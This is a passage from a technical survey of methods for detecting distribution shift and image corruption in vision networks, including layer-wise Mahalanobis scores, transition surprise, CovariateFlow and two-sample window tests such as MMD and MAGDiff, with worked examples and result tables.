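These experiments seem to support contradictory advice about which layers to use. The results from probes on the pretrained network support using the middle layers under corruption, while those from probes on fine-tuned networks and the groups found by Athreya and Rosen support using the last layers. The correlation reported by Sabour and colleagues comes from an average over the whole network.

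Differences in training explain much of the conflict. A network trained for the task being tested builds its class distinctions mainly in the last layers, while one trained for something else may lose relevant detail there. The encoders Lehmann and colleagues tested resemble the second case, because they stayed frozen while only a linear classifier learned the new task. If their last layers also lose detail under corruption, the image representations could keep their broad arrangement, and so a high CKA, while losing the finer differences between classes. A probe at each of the four measured depths could test this.

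The two studies also used different readouts. Odonnat and colleagues used the class token, while Sabour and colleagues used the patch average, so their depth profiles could differ even with identical images and weights.

The layer that drifts most need not be the layer that loses the most information. An early layer's representation may shift with every change in brightness and still keep the information needed to recognize a dog, while a small shift in a late layer can move the image across the decision boundary, so that the model classifies the dog as a wolf. An early layer might therefore be best for detecting that a lens has changed, and a later one for predicting errors. Choosing between them on evidence would require measuring drift and probe accuracy at every layer of the same model, along with the model's own errors, separately for each corruption.

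## Detecting a single shifted image from its path through the layers

An operator who doesn't know which layer a corruption will disturb can score an image at every layer. Each score compares the image's vector with reference vectors from the same layer, so the method needs no clean copy of the image. Researchers have built several detectors this way since 2018, but they have mostly tested them on images of unknown classes rather than corrupted images of known classes.

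### A distance at every layer

In 2018, Lee and colleagues introduced a layer-by-layer detector for both out-of-distribution images and adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier. At each layer, the detector computes the Mahalanobis distance from the image's vector to each class mean, using one covariance shared by all classes, and keeps the smallest as the score (as described in *LogitDynamics*, Beigelman and Freiman, 2026).

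Using a separate mean for each class makes the score stricter than using one overall mean. Suppose dog images lie around −10 along some direction and wolf images around 10, each class with a standard deviation of 1. An image at 0 lies exactly on the overall mean but is ten standard deviations from either class mean.

ViT-Base gives 12 such scores per image, and there is no obvious way to combine them. If an image's standardised score is 5 at layer 3 and 0.2 at the other 11, a detector that uses only the last layer will miss it. The average of 0.6 hardly stands out. The maximum would flag the image, but it also picks out the largest chance fluctuation in every clean image.

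Another option is to learn a weight for each layer. Beigelman and Freiman's version of the method does this by training a linear classifier on the 12 or more layer scores. The training requires labelled examples of what the detector should find, which for shift detection means shifted images. A classifier trained on noisy images might rely on layer 3 and miss a blur that shows up at layer 9.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared variants of the Mahalanobis distance on many pretrained vision models and found that no variant was reliable on all of them. Results depended heavily on the representation, including on the pretraining data.

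### Smoothness between layers

BLOOD, which Jelenić and colleagues developed for text encoders in 2024, scores how smoothly a representation changes from one layer to the next, rather than its position at each layer. A block is smooth around an input if small changes to that input produce only small changes in the output. It is rough there if, for example, changing one input number from 1.00 to 1.01 moves the output by 0.5. Training tends to make a network smoother around its training data, so roughness suggests that an input is unfamiliar.

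Smoothness varies widely among image networks even without any shift. De la Jara and colleagues changed the vectors at each block by 5% and measured whether later blocks shrank or enlarged the change. A plain ViT-B usually shrank it. Swin, a transformer whose stages decrease in resolution, enlarged it towards the end of its third stage. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, enlarged it strongly in its third stage. Each network's pattern across blocks was almost the same on CIFAR-10 as on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with correlations between 0.94 and 1.00.

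A smoothness detector would therefore need a separate normal range for every layer of every network. If ViT-B's blocks also shrink disturbances from noise or blur, those disturbances will be harder to detect at the last layer than at earlier ones. They may not, because De la Jara and colleagues perturbed the hidden vectors, while a real corruption enters through the pixels and affects every token at once.

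### Combining layers without examples of the shift

Two methods from 2025 combine several layers. X-Mahalanobis, by Wei and colleagues, learns a mixture of a transformer's features from different depths and computes a Mahalanobis distance on the mixture. The method in *Mysteries of the Deep*, by Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, requires no training and is for CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and captions.

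They start from Maximum Concept Matching, which compares the image's vector with the vector of a caption for each known class, such as "a photo of a dog". The score at layer $l$ is

$$S^{(l)}(x) = \max_j \frac{\exp\left(\cos(I_l(x), T_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\cos(I_l(x), T_k)/\tau\right)},$$

where $I_l(x)$ is the image vector at that layer after CLIP's own final projection, $T_j$ is the caption vector for class $j$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score favours the closest caption. A low score means that no known class matches well. The method averages the scores of several layers, always including the last.

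It picks the layers from unlabelled reference images alone. For each candidate combination, it computes the averaged score of every reference image, sorts the scores into a histogram, and calculates the entropy

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. The combination with the lowest entropy wins, on the reasoning that tightly clustered reference scores leave more room for shifted images to stand apart.

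That reasoning can fail when the bins are fixed, because the rule can then reward a layer that carries no information. Suppose the last layer gives four reference images the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the bins are 0.2 wide, starting at 0. Each image has its own bin, and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. Suppose also that an early layer gives every image, reference or shifted, a score of 0.05. Averaging the two layers changes the reference scores to 0.075, 0.175, 0.275 and 0.375, which fill only two bins, and the entropy falls to 0.69. But the ranking of all images stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

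The gains are nevertheless large for CLIP. With ImageNet as the reference set and four other image collections as the shifted data, mean FPR95 fell from 42.3% to 30.7% for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and from 45.6% to 29.0% for its ViT-B/32. The ViT-B/16 results varied by collection, with FPR95 falling from 57.3% to 25.5% on a collection of textures but rising from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a collection of scenes.

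These gains came from combining layers. Few intermediate layers beat the last one on their own, and in most networks the best single layer was at or near the end. Combining three to six well-chosen layers helped most. Ordinary supervised vision transformers gained little, and two of the contrastive models, CLIP's ViT-L/14 and the Perception Encoder, got worse as more layers were added. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute the difference to how predictions change with depth. In the smaller CLIP transformers, intermediate layers produce varied but mostly compatible predictions. In supervised transformers, early layers spread probability almost evenly over the classes, so they contribute little to a score based on confidence.

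The best combination of layers also changes with the reference set, so a camera operator can't assume that layers chosen for other images will suit their own. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) applied layer-wise matching to medical images with a medical version of CLIP. Early layers detected shifts best in microscope images of tissue, where fine texture matters, while middle layers did better on brain scans, which have a regular anatomical structure.

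### Transition surprise, step by step

Lee's detector and the CLIP method score each layer separately and then combine the results. De la Jara and colleagues instead check whether an image's vector at one layer fits its vector at the layer before. They compute their score, which they call transition surprise, in four steps.

The detector computes the average vector $\mu_l^c$ of each class $c$ at each layer $l$ from labelled reference images. The sequence of a class's averages across the layers is its class route. A new image has no label, so the detector assigns it to the class whose average is nearest at the last layer.

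Second, they subtract the class route from the image's own vectors. The remainder is the residual:

$$r_l(x,c) = h_l(x) - \mu_l^c.$$

Suppose a representation is a single number, and the dog class averages 2.0 at layer 5 and 3.0 at layer 6. A new image assigned to that class has values of 2.5 and 3.4, so its residuals, or differences from the class average, are 0.5 and 0.4. The image's step of 0.9 between the layers is the sum of the class average's step, 1.0, and the change in the image's residual, −0.1.

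Third, a small neural network $f$ predicts the next residual from the current one. The same network handles every layer, with an extra learned vector that indicates the current layer. It is trained only on reference images, and the vision model stays frozen. If $f$ predicts a residual of 1.0 at layer 6 and the actual residual is 0.4, the error is 0.6.

Fourth, the detector divides each squared error by the mean squared error $\hat\sigma_{l,d}^2$ that the predictor makes on reference images, for that layer and that component $d$ of the vector. It then adds up the results:

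$$D(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sum_d \frac{\left(r_{l+1,d}(x)-\hat r_{l+1,d}(x)\right)^2}{\hat\sigma_{l,d}^2}.$$

If the usual error for this component is 0.2, an error of 0.6 contributes $(0.6/0.2)^2 = 9$. If the usual error is 0.6, the same error contributes 1, which is the average contribution on reference images. An error of a given size therefore contributes more where the predictor is normally more accurate.

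For ViT-Base there are 11 transitions and 768 components, so the sum has 8,448 terms and averages about 8,448 over the images used for fitting. If the terms were independent and the errors normally distributed, the total would have a standard deviation of about 130. Sixteen components with three times their usual error, each contributing about 9 instead of 1, would then raise the total by about one standard deviation. A 5% increase in every error would raise it by about 866, or more than six standard deviations. The score is therefore more sensitive to small irregularities everywhere than to large ones in a few places. Real errors are correlated, which makes the total vary more between clean images and weakens this effect.

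De la Jara and colleagues don't use $D$ by itself in their main tests. They combine it with a score $S_0$ from the last layer. After rescaling both to a standard mean and spread on held-out reference images, they fit a straight line that predicts $\tilde D$ from $\tilde S_0$, and add only the part of $\tilde D$ that the line doesn't explain:

$$S(x) = \tilde S_0(x) + 0.3\left[\tilde D(x) - a\,\tilde S_0(x) - b\right].$$

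Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0. An image with a last-layer score of 1 then has an expected surprise of 0.5. The combined score stays at 1 if the actual surprise is also 0.5, but rises to 1.75 if the actual surprise is 3.

They set the weight to 0.3 in advance and kept it for every network and dataset. When they later tried other weights on 17 cases, every value from 0.1 to 1 gave an average improvement. The improvement levelled off near 0.5, but the largest loss on any one test collection kept growing as the weight increased, so 0.3 was a cautious choice.

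### Why earlier layers can add anything

The last layer is computed from the earlier ones, so it may seem odd that they hold further evidence. Let $E$ be the last vector and $R$ the earlier ones, and let $P$ and $Q$ be their joint distributions for reference and shifted images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{R,E}\|Q_{R,E}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_E\|Q_E) + \mathbb{E}_{e\sim P_E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{R|E=e}\|Q_{R|E=e}).$$

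The first part is the difference visible at the last layer. The second, which is never negative, is the difference that remains among images with the same last-layer vector. Earlier layers can therefore help whenever the network discards evidence of the shift before the last layer. For example, a network trained to ignore fog might represent dogs in fog and dogs in clear weather identically at the last layer but differently at layer 4.

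De la Jara and colleagues add that a network's later states cannot contain evidence of shift that an earlier state lacks. This applies to a path only if each recorded vector determines the next, in which case the first vector already holds all the evidence in the path and later layers only make it easier to use. A class token does not determine the next one, because each block adds information from the patches, so a path of class tokens can contain evidence that its first vector lacks.

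### Is it really the path?

Calling an image's successive vectors a "trajectory" implies that the connection between them matters, not just the vectors themselves. De la Jara and colleagues tested for this connection by using a linear predictor to estimate an image's next residual, first from its own current residual and then from a different image's. This shuffling leaves the collection of vectors at each layer unchanged and breaks only the link between each image's vectors across layers.

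For a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, correctly matched residuals explained 77% of the variance in the next residuals, while shuffled residuals explained none. Matched residuals did better than shuffled ones in all 16 combinations of eight networks and two datasets.

This check is sound, but a residual network would almost certainly pass it, because most of an image's vector carries over to the next layer. The results for Swin and ConvNeXt fit this explanation. Their vectors were recorded at the ends of stages, many blocks apart, and matched residuals explained only about 43% and 42% of the variance on CIFAR-10. The test shows that an image's vectors are linked across layers, but not that a break in the link reveals a shifted image. De la Jara and colleagues say that these controls do not measure detection.

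Other experiments suggest that the exact order of the layers isn't important. Predicting backwards, from a later layer to an earlier one, was easier than predicting forwards for every type of predictor tested. More complex predictors that process the whole sequence of preceding layers were no better at detection on average.

Subtracting the class route also made little difference in the combined detector. With CIFAR-10 as the reference set, mean FPR95 over four networks was 17.7% with raw vectors and 17.2% with residuals. The subtraction helped much more when a trajectory detector used no last-layer score, lowering mean FPR95 on five ImageNet encoders from 46.1% to 38.1%.

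In a stronger control, De la Jara and colleagues added different scores to Mahalanobis++, a last-layer detector that rescales vectors to length 1 before measuring distance. On average across 24 tests, adding transition surprise lowered FPR95 by 3.40 points and adding X-Mahalanobis lowered it by 1.46, while adding random numbers raised it by 0.79. The formula for combining scores therefore doesn't explain the gain.

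### Detection results on unknown classes

The main test paired each of 38 networks with each of four reference sets, for a total of 152 cases. The networks included 14 plain vision transformers and 17 convolutional networks. The reference sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and versions of ImageNet with 200 and 1,000 classes. De la Jara and colleagues left out a fifth set, of handwritten digits, because last-layer detectors already made almost no errors on it.

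Adding transition surprise to Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR95 in 131 of the 152 cases, by 4.33 points on average. FPR95 fell in all 76 CIFAR cases but in only 55 of the 76 ImageNet cases. The table gives mean FPR95 in percent, before and after adding transition surprise. It separates "near" test collections, whose unknown classes resemble the known ones, from "far" ones. Relative Mahalanobis corrects the class distance for how unusual the image is overall, and nearest-neighbour distance compares the image with individual reference images.

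| Score it was added to | Near collections | Cases improved | Far collections | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9 → 40.8 | 101 of 152 | 24.8 → 19.2 | 141 of 152 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6 → 38.0 | 119 of 152 | 24.1 → 13.7 | 151 of 152 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 46.2 → 45.5 | 74 of 152 | 22.4 → 18.6 | 121 of 152 |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.9 → 46.6 | 117 of 152 | 29.2 → 18.5 | 134 of 152 |

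Every detector improved more on far collections, even though it had fewer errors to remove there. De la Jara and colleagues explain that a network often assigns an image from a near collection to a plausible known class, and the image then follows that class's path through the layers.

X-Mahalanobis, which already combines several layers, gained the least from transition surprise. On near collections it improved in fewer than half the cases. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using intermediate layers at all, rather than from predicting one layer from another.

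The gains also differ widely between similar transformers, which the averages don't show. With CIFAR-100 as the reference set, adding transition surprise to Mahalanobis++ raised the AUROC of a ViT-B/16 only from 96.2% to 96.9%. For DeiT III, a transformer of the same size with a different training recipe, it raised AUROC from 85.2% to 91.8% and lowered FPR95 from 50.5% to 36.2%. Both networks have 12 blocks, so neither depth nor architecture explains the difference.

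### Predicting mistakes instead of shift

Beigelman and Freiman's detector, LogitDynamics, uses a vision transformer's layers to estimate whether the network's answer is wrong, rather than whether the image is shifted. It can therefore be correct to flag a clean image of a known class if the network misclassifies it.

The method trains a linear probe on the class token at each layer of a ViT-Large. From the last several layers, it records the scores of the network's final predicted class and its strongest competitors, along with measures of how stable the leading class is. If four successive layers and the final classifier give wolf, dog, wolf, dog, dog, the leading class changes at three of four steps, and dog stays in the lead only from the fourth of these layers onward. A separate linear classifier, trained on predictions known to be right or wrong, uses these features to estimate the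 risk of error.

Beigelman and Freiman measure success by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that the network got wrong, and recall is the share of the network's errors that the detector flags. A random detector's score is about equal to the network's error rate, so the first row of the table shows chance performance.

| Error detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
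|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance at every layer | 0.324 | 0.106 | 0.495 |
| Gap between the top two final scores | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Several top final scores, learned weights | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

Lee's layer-wise distance finds the network's mistakes only slightly better than chance on CIFAR-100 and the scene dataset Places365, even though Beigelman and Freiman trained its layer weights on the network's errors. Most ordinary photographs that a network gets wrong lie between two classes, as a husky does between dog and wolf, and are not far from the training data. A detector that is good at finding unfamiliar images can therefore still be bad at finding mistakes.

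Tracking an image through the layers improves error prediction only a little. LogitDynamics beats the learned combination of final scores by 0.036 on ImageNet and 0.027 on CIFAR-100, but falls 0.005 short of it on Places365. Including the stability measures reduced performance by 0.011 on average when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and raised it by 0.016 when they came from different datasets. This could mean that unstable predictions are a useful sign of error under shift, but the three datasets consist of ordinary photographs, so these tests don't show how LogitDynamics would respond to noise or fog.

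### How far the evidence reaches corruptions

De la Jara and colleagues test detection using only images of unknown classes as the shifted images. A corrupted photograph of a dog resembles a near collection because the network may still assign it to a suitable class, in which case it follows that class's route, but it also resembles a far collection because its visual statistics are unusual. The far collections, such as textures and house numbers, change both class and appearance, so the large gains on them don't show how well transition surprise would detect blur.

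De la Jara and colleagues passed corrupted images from CIFAR-100-C through six networks, but to measure classification accuracy rather than to detect shift. Using only clean images, they trained a linear probe on the update each block adds, and combined these probes with one on the last layer. Over six corruptions at five severities, accuracy for ViT-B rose from 58.5% to 60.8%. Combining two separately trained last-layer probes raised it by only 0.1 points, so the gain isn't just the usual benefit of averaging several classifiers. Accuracy improved in 169 of 180 combinations of network, corruption and severity. Most of the 11 exceptions involved CLIP or DeiT III under added noise or the strongest contrast change.

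This result shows that intermediate updates keep some class information under corruption, but detection requires a change in the path that clean images rarely show. A corrupted image could keep its class information at every layer and still follow a typical path, so accuracy would improve but the detector would not flag the image.

The design of transition surprise also suggests that it will miss some corruptions. Suppose a brightness change adds the same vector $v$ to an image's representation at every layer. If the predictor has learned to predict that the next residual equals the current one, its prediction also shifts by $v$, and the error is the same as for a clean image. If it has learned to predict 0.8 times the current residual, the error changes by only $0.2v$. Even a large displacement at the first recorded layer adds nothing directly to $D$, because the sum starts with the first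 transition. The real predictor is nonlinear and may respond erratically to unfamiliar residuals, which would help detection. The last-layer score in the combined detector might also register $v$.

The magnitude and angle features of an image's path are better suited to detecting a single shifted image, but Sabour and colleagues use them only to analyse and plot how clean and corrupted images differ. Features whose curves look well separated can still detect single corrupted images poorly. For example, if the values for clean and corrupted images follow normal distributions with the same spread and means one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is 0.76, and a detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches only about 26% of the corrupted images.

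*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Its detector, SAID, looks for unusual features in new images using sparse autoencoders trained on the layers of a classifier. These networks rewrite a vector as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. For both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, SAID had the best average results among the methods tested on both semantic and covariate shift. Using intermediate layers instead of only the last one raised its AUROC on every dataset in that comparison. However, covariate shift can include changes such as artistic style, so an average over covariate datasets doesn't show how well a detector finds noise, blur or compression specifically.

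### A comparison from outside the classifier

A detector can find corruption without using the classifier. CovariateFlow, from *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024), works directly on pixels. It blurs each image slightly to split it into a smooth part $x_L$ and the fine detail $x_H$ that the blur removes. A normalising flow, a generative model that can compute exact probabilities, then learns from clean images which fine detail usually accompanies a given smooth part. Sensor noise adds detail that is unusual for the smooth part, and a defocused lens removes detail that would usually be there.

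The obvious score is the log-likelihood, $\log p(x_H \mid x_L)$, with low values counting as suspicious. It works for noise but fails for blur, because the model considers missing detail highly probable. A second score, the length of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the image, behaves the other way round. It responds to blur and colour changes and misses noise. Viviers and colleagues therefore measure how far each quantity departs from its clean average in either direction, and add the two:

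$$\mathrm{NSD}(x) = \left|\frac{\log p(x)-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{\|\nabla_x \log p(x)\|-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations on clean images. An image scores 4 if its log-likelihood is three standard deviations above the mean and its gradient norm is one standard deviation below its mean.

CovariateFlow was tested on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet200-C, a 200-class version of ImageNet-C, at 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the corruptions.

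| CovariateFlow score | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 18.7 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 28.6 | 29.0 |
| Gradient length | 65.6 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 |
| Combined (NSD) | 64.2 | 64.7 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 80.0 |

CovariateFlow's combined score has a mean AUROC of 72.3%, and 74.9% on CIFAR-10-C. De la Jara and colleagues report AUROC values above 95% for many networks on CIFAR-10, but for a different task, so the two sets of results can't be ranked against each other. CovariateFlow's results show that even a detector designed for corruptions and trained on clean images from the right dataset misses many corrupted images. JPEG compression is notoriously hard to detect, and Viviers and colleagues claim only some success with it.

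The AUROC values in the log-likelihood row are far below 50%, which means that the score separates the images well but in the wrong direction. If it flagged images that are too probable instead of too improbable, its mean AUROC would be 74.5%, slightly higher than the combined score's. Its AUROC would be 81.3% at severity 1 and 71.0% at severity 5.

A corruption detector should find strong corruption more easily than weak corruption. Part of the reversal has a harmless explanation, because stronger noise makes images less probable, which works against the reversed rule. But 81.3% is high for corruptions that are often barely visible. The corrupted files may all differ from the clean ones in some other way, such as the light JPEG compression that Hendrycks and Dietterich applied to ImageNet-C, or a different resizing step. Viviers and colleagues warn that resizing can change fine detail considerably.

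The same problem could affect detectors that use a classifier's layers. If every corrupted image has gone through an extra round of compression and no clean image has, the detector could respond to the compression and appear to recognise fog. Researchers can prevent this by saving the clean images with the same resizing and compression as the corrupted ones, a "severity 0" version, and using these as the unshifted set. De la Jara and colleagues already have a trained predictor for clean CIFAR-100 and have run networks on its corrupted versions. Computing $D$ on the clean and corrupted sets, separately for each corruption and severity, would show whether transition surprise detects corruption and whether it adds anything to a last-layer score.

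## Detecting a shift from a batch of images

A corruption too mild to detect in one image can be easy to detect across a hundred, because its effect appears in every image while the differences between scenes average out. Window detectors rely on this averaging and don't need clean copies of the new images.

### The two-sample test

Window detectors use a two-sample test, which starts by assuming that the reference set and the window come from the same distribution. A statistic measures how much the two sets differ, and the detector raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate, usually 5% of unshifted windows. Many papers report the result as a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed when nothing has shifted. With a 5% false alarm rate, the detector raises an alarm when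 the p-value is 0.05 or less.

One widely used statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With reference vectors $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and window vectors $y_1,\dots,y_n$, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, estimate its square as

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,y_j), \qquad \kappa(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma}.$$

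The kernel $\kappa$ is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and $\sigma$ is the median distance between pairs of vectors in the pooled sets. Suppose each representation is a single number, the reference set is 0 and 1, and the window is 3 and 4. Then $\sigma$ is 2.5. The average similarity is 0.67 within each set and 0.065 across the sets, so the estimate is 0.67 + 0.67 − 2 × 0.065 = 1.21.

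A permutation test shows whether 1.21 is large. If nothing has shifted, the division into reference and window is arbitrary, so we can recompute the statistic for every other way of dividing the same four numbers. Pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 4 gives −0.72, and pairing 0 with 4 and 1 with 3 gives −0.49. The real division gives the largest of the three values, so the p-value is 1/3. This is the lowest possible p-value with two images in each set, however different the sets are. With four in each set there are 35 divisions, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03. For larger sets, software computes the statistic for a few hundred or thousand random divisions and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

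Permutation thresholds keep the false alarm rate close to its target on transformer vectors. *What FID Hides* (2026) applied a permutation test to class tokens from DINO ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer trained without labels. In 500 comparisons between two sets of 200 images with no shift between them, the test raised false alarms 5.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 4.8% on Tiny ImageNet, against a target of 5%. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) measured false alarm rates between 4.6% and 6.3% for eight current tests on CIFAR-10.

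An operator could instead set the threshold by running the detector on many clean windows, but the threshold is unreliable if there are too few. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which monitors text classifiers, used only 50 clean streams to set each threshold, aiming for a 3% false alarm rate. Actual rates ranged from 2% to 10%, though noisy thresholds may not be the only cause of the difference.

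Permutation also assumes that the images are interchangeable, and consecutive frames from one camera don't meet that assumption. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single window, so testing a new window every hour requires a method built for repeated testing, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026).

### Testing one feature at a time

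MMD compares whole vectors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of a single feature, meaning one number in the vector. Let $F_p(z)$ be the share of reference images whose value is at most $z$, and $F_q(z)$ the same share in the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$Z=\sup_z |F_p(z)-F_q(z)|.$$

If 30% of reference images and 55% of window images have a value of at most 1.2, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap, then $Z$ is 0.25.

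ViT-Base has 768 features per layer. Testing each one separately at a 5% false alarm rate would give about 38 false alarms on an average clean window. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, so a feature's p-value must be no higher than 0.05/768, or about 0.000065, to count as a detection.

Correcting for 768 tests reduces sensitivity less than the number of tests suggests. With a window of 100 images and a very large reference set, a single test needs a gap of about 0.14 to detect a shift, while the corrected tests need about 0.23. The required gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the window size, so the corrected tests need about 2.8 times as many images to detect the same gap.

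Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half the clean images have the feature vector (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), and a corruption turns these into (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each feature is still 1 for half the images, so the KS tests detect no difference, but MMD does.

### *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues compared representations and statistical tests to find which detect a shift from the fewest images. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits, they tried raw pixels, principal components, random projections, the compressed codes of trained and untrained autoencoders, and the softmax outputs of a ResNet-18 classifier. They also trained a domain classifier, a network that learns to tell new images from reference images. If it does better than chance on held-out images, the two sets differ.

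They simulated ten shifts: three strengths of Gaussian noise, three strengths of combined rotation, translation and zoom, adversarial changes, the removal of images from one class, and two mixtures. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a test at the 5% level detected the shift.

| Representation and test | 10 images | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
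|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 19 | 47 | 51 | 70 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20 | 40 | 45 | 61 |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3 | 26 | 41 | 54 |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14 | 22 | 32 | 55 |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 11 | 28 | 51 |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction for multiple testing. The softmax outputs, which any classifier already produces, gave the best results overall. Their correction was mild because there were only ten classes. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a test would need a p-value a hundred times smaller to detect a shift.

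The domain classifier did badly on small windows because it has to learn the difference from half of the available images. More recent versions make better use of the classifier's scores. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) reports higher power than the standard classifier test, even with a weak classifier, at every severity of blur, swirl or noise tested on CIFAR-10 images.

Mild noise was harder to detect than the averages suggest. With 1,000 images, KS tests on the softmax outputs detected the strongest noise in 87% of runs, the middle strength in 23% and the weakest in 10%. With 10,000 images, detection of the middle strength rose only to 37%. Each percentage is based on 30 runs (two datasets, three shares of altered images and five random splits), so 10% is three runs.

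A shift that affects only some of the images is also harder to detect. With 100 images, the same tests detected 64% of shifts that affected every image and 25% of those that affected a tenth of the images. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated this protocol. For rotation, translation and zoom, the median p-value fell below the threshold with 200 or more images when all were altered, and with 500 or more when half were. When a tenth were altered, it stayed above the threshold at every window size. An occasional fault, such as a smear in one frame in ten, may therefore be easier to catch by checking each image separately.

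With large samples, the tests can instead detect shifts too small to matter. They flagged a difference between the original MNIST training and test sets, which researchers had treated as a random split. Rabanser and colleagues traced the difference to the digit 6, which leans slightly further to the right in the training set. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 2.7\times10^{-10}$) but harmless to the classifier.

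### MAGDiff and activation graphs

*Failing Loudly* used the classifier's outputs but not its hidden layers. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) used earlier layers, reasoning that each layer may discard evidence of a shift.

Arnal and colleagues use a dense layer, in which every input connects to every output. Let $W_{ji}$ be the weight from input $i$ to output $j$, and $x$ the vector that enters the layer. The activation graph of an image is the table of all products $W_{ji}x_i$, the amount that each connection carries. They average these tables over clean training images of each class, then measure a new image's distance from each class's average table. They use KS tests with a Bonferroni correction to compare these distances between the window and the reference set.

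The tables can be dispensed with, because the weights are the same for every image. If $\mu_i^c$ is the average of input $i$ for class $c$, the squared distance is

$$\sum_i \Big(\sum_j W_{ji}^2\Big)\,(x_i-\mu_i^c)^2.$$

MAGDiff is therefore a distance from the class average that weights each feature by the strength of its outgoing connections. If a feature has outgoing weights of 3 and 4, moving it by 1 adds $3^2+4^2=25$ to the squared distance. If its weights are 0 and 1, the same move adds 1. The Mahalanobis distance instead weights features by how little they vary among clean images. At the last dense layer, MAGDiff uses the final embedding that enters the classification head, not the outputs.

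Arnal and colleagues tested a small convolutional network with four dense layers on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, house numbers and ten ImageNet classes. They applied Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur or a geometric change at six intensities to 25%, 50% or all of the images, and tested windows of 10 to 1,000 images. The table gives power, in percent, for MNIST with 100 images, half of them altered. Each figure comes from 1,500 random draws.

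| Shift | Features tested | Intensity 1 | Intensity 3 | Intensity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | MAGDiff | 7.2 | 61.9 | 98.9 |
| Noise | Softmax outputs | 0.0 | 1.5 | 72.3 |
| Blur | MAGDiff | 3.7 | 27.7 | 85.0 |
| Blur | Softmax outputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Geometric change | MAGDiff | 10.3 | 53.5 | 90.6 |
| Geometric change | Softmax outputs | 0.0 | 2.1 | 37.0 |

The zeros in the table suggest that the comparison isn't quite fair. A test with a true false alarm rate of 5% would fire about 75 times in 1,500 draws even without a shift. The softmax test never fired at the lowest intensity, so its real false alarm rate must have been far below 5% and its threshold stricter than necessary. Arnal and colleagues checked that false alarms stayed under 5% but did not check whether they were equally common for both methods. Thresholds taken from clean windows would narrow the gap by an unknown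 amount.

MAGDiff also had higher average power across datasets, shifts and intensities, at 40.7% against 24.7% for windows of 100 images and 80.4% against 59.2% for windows of 1,000. Arnal and colleagues chose intensities that ranged from almost undetectable to obvious, so these averages are useful for ranking the two methods but don't predict the power an operator would get.

MAGDiff detected shifts better when it used an earlier layer. On MNIST, its average power rose from 51.9% at the last dense layer to 56.4% two layers earlier. On FashionMNIST, it rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. The softmax outputs reached 46.2% there, so MAGDiff outperformed them only when it used an earlier layer. All of these layers come after the convolutional part of the network, which does most of the processing of noise and blur.

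Testing MAGDiff and the softmax outputs together gave no clear improvement, which Arnal and colleagues attribute to the Bonferroni correction. But correcting for twenty tests instead of ten should require only about 12% more images to detect the same difference, so the softmax outputs probably added little information beyond what MAGDiff already provided.

Arnal and colleagues did not test a transformer, but transformers have many dense layers, including two in every feedforward network. Applying the method to a vision transformer would require deciding which of the 197 tokens to use, or how to average them.

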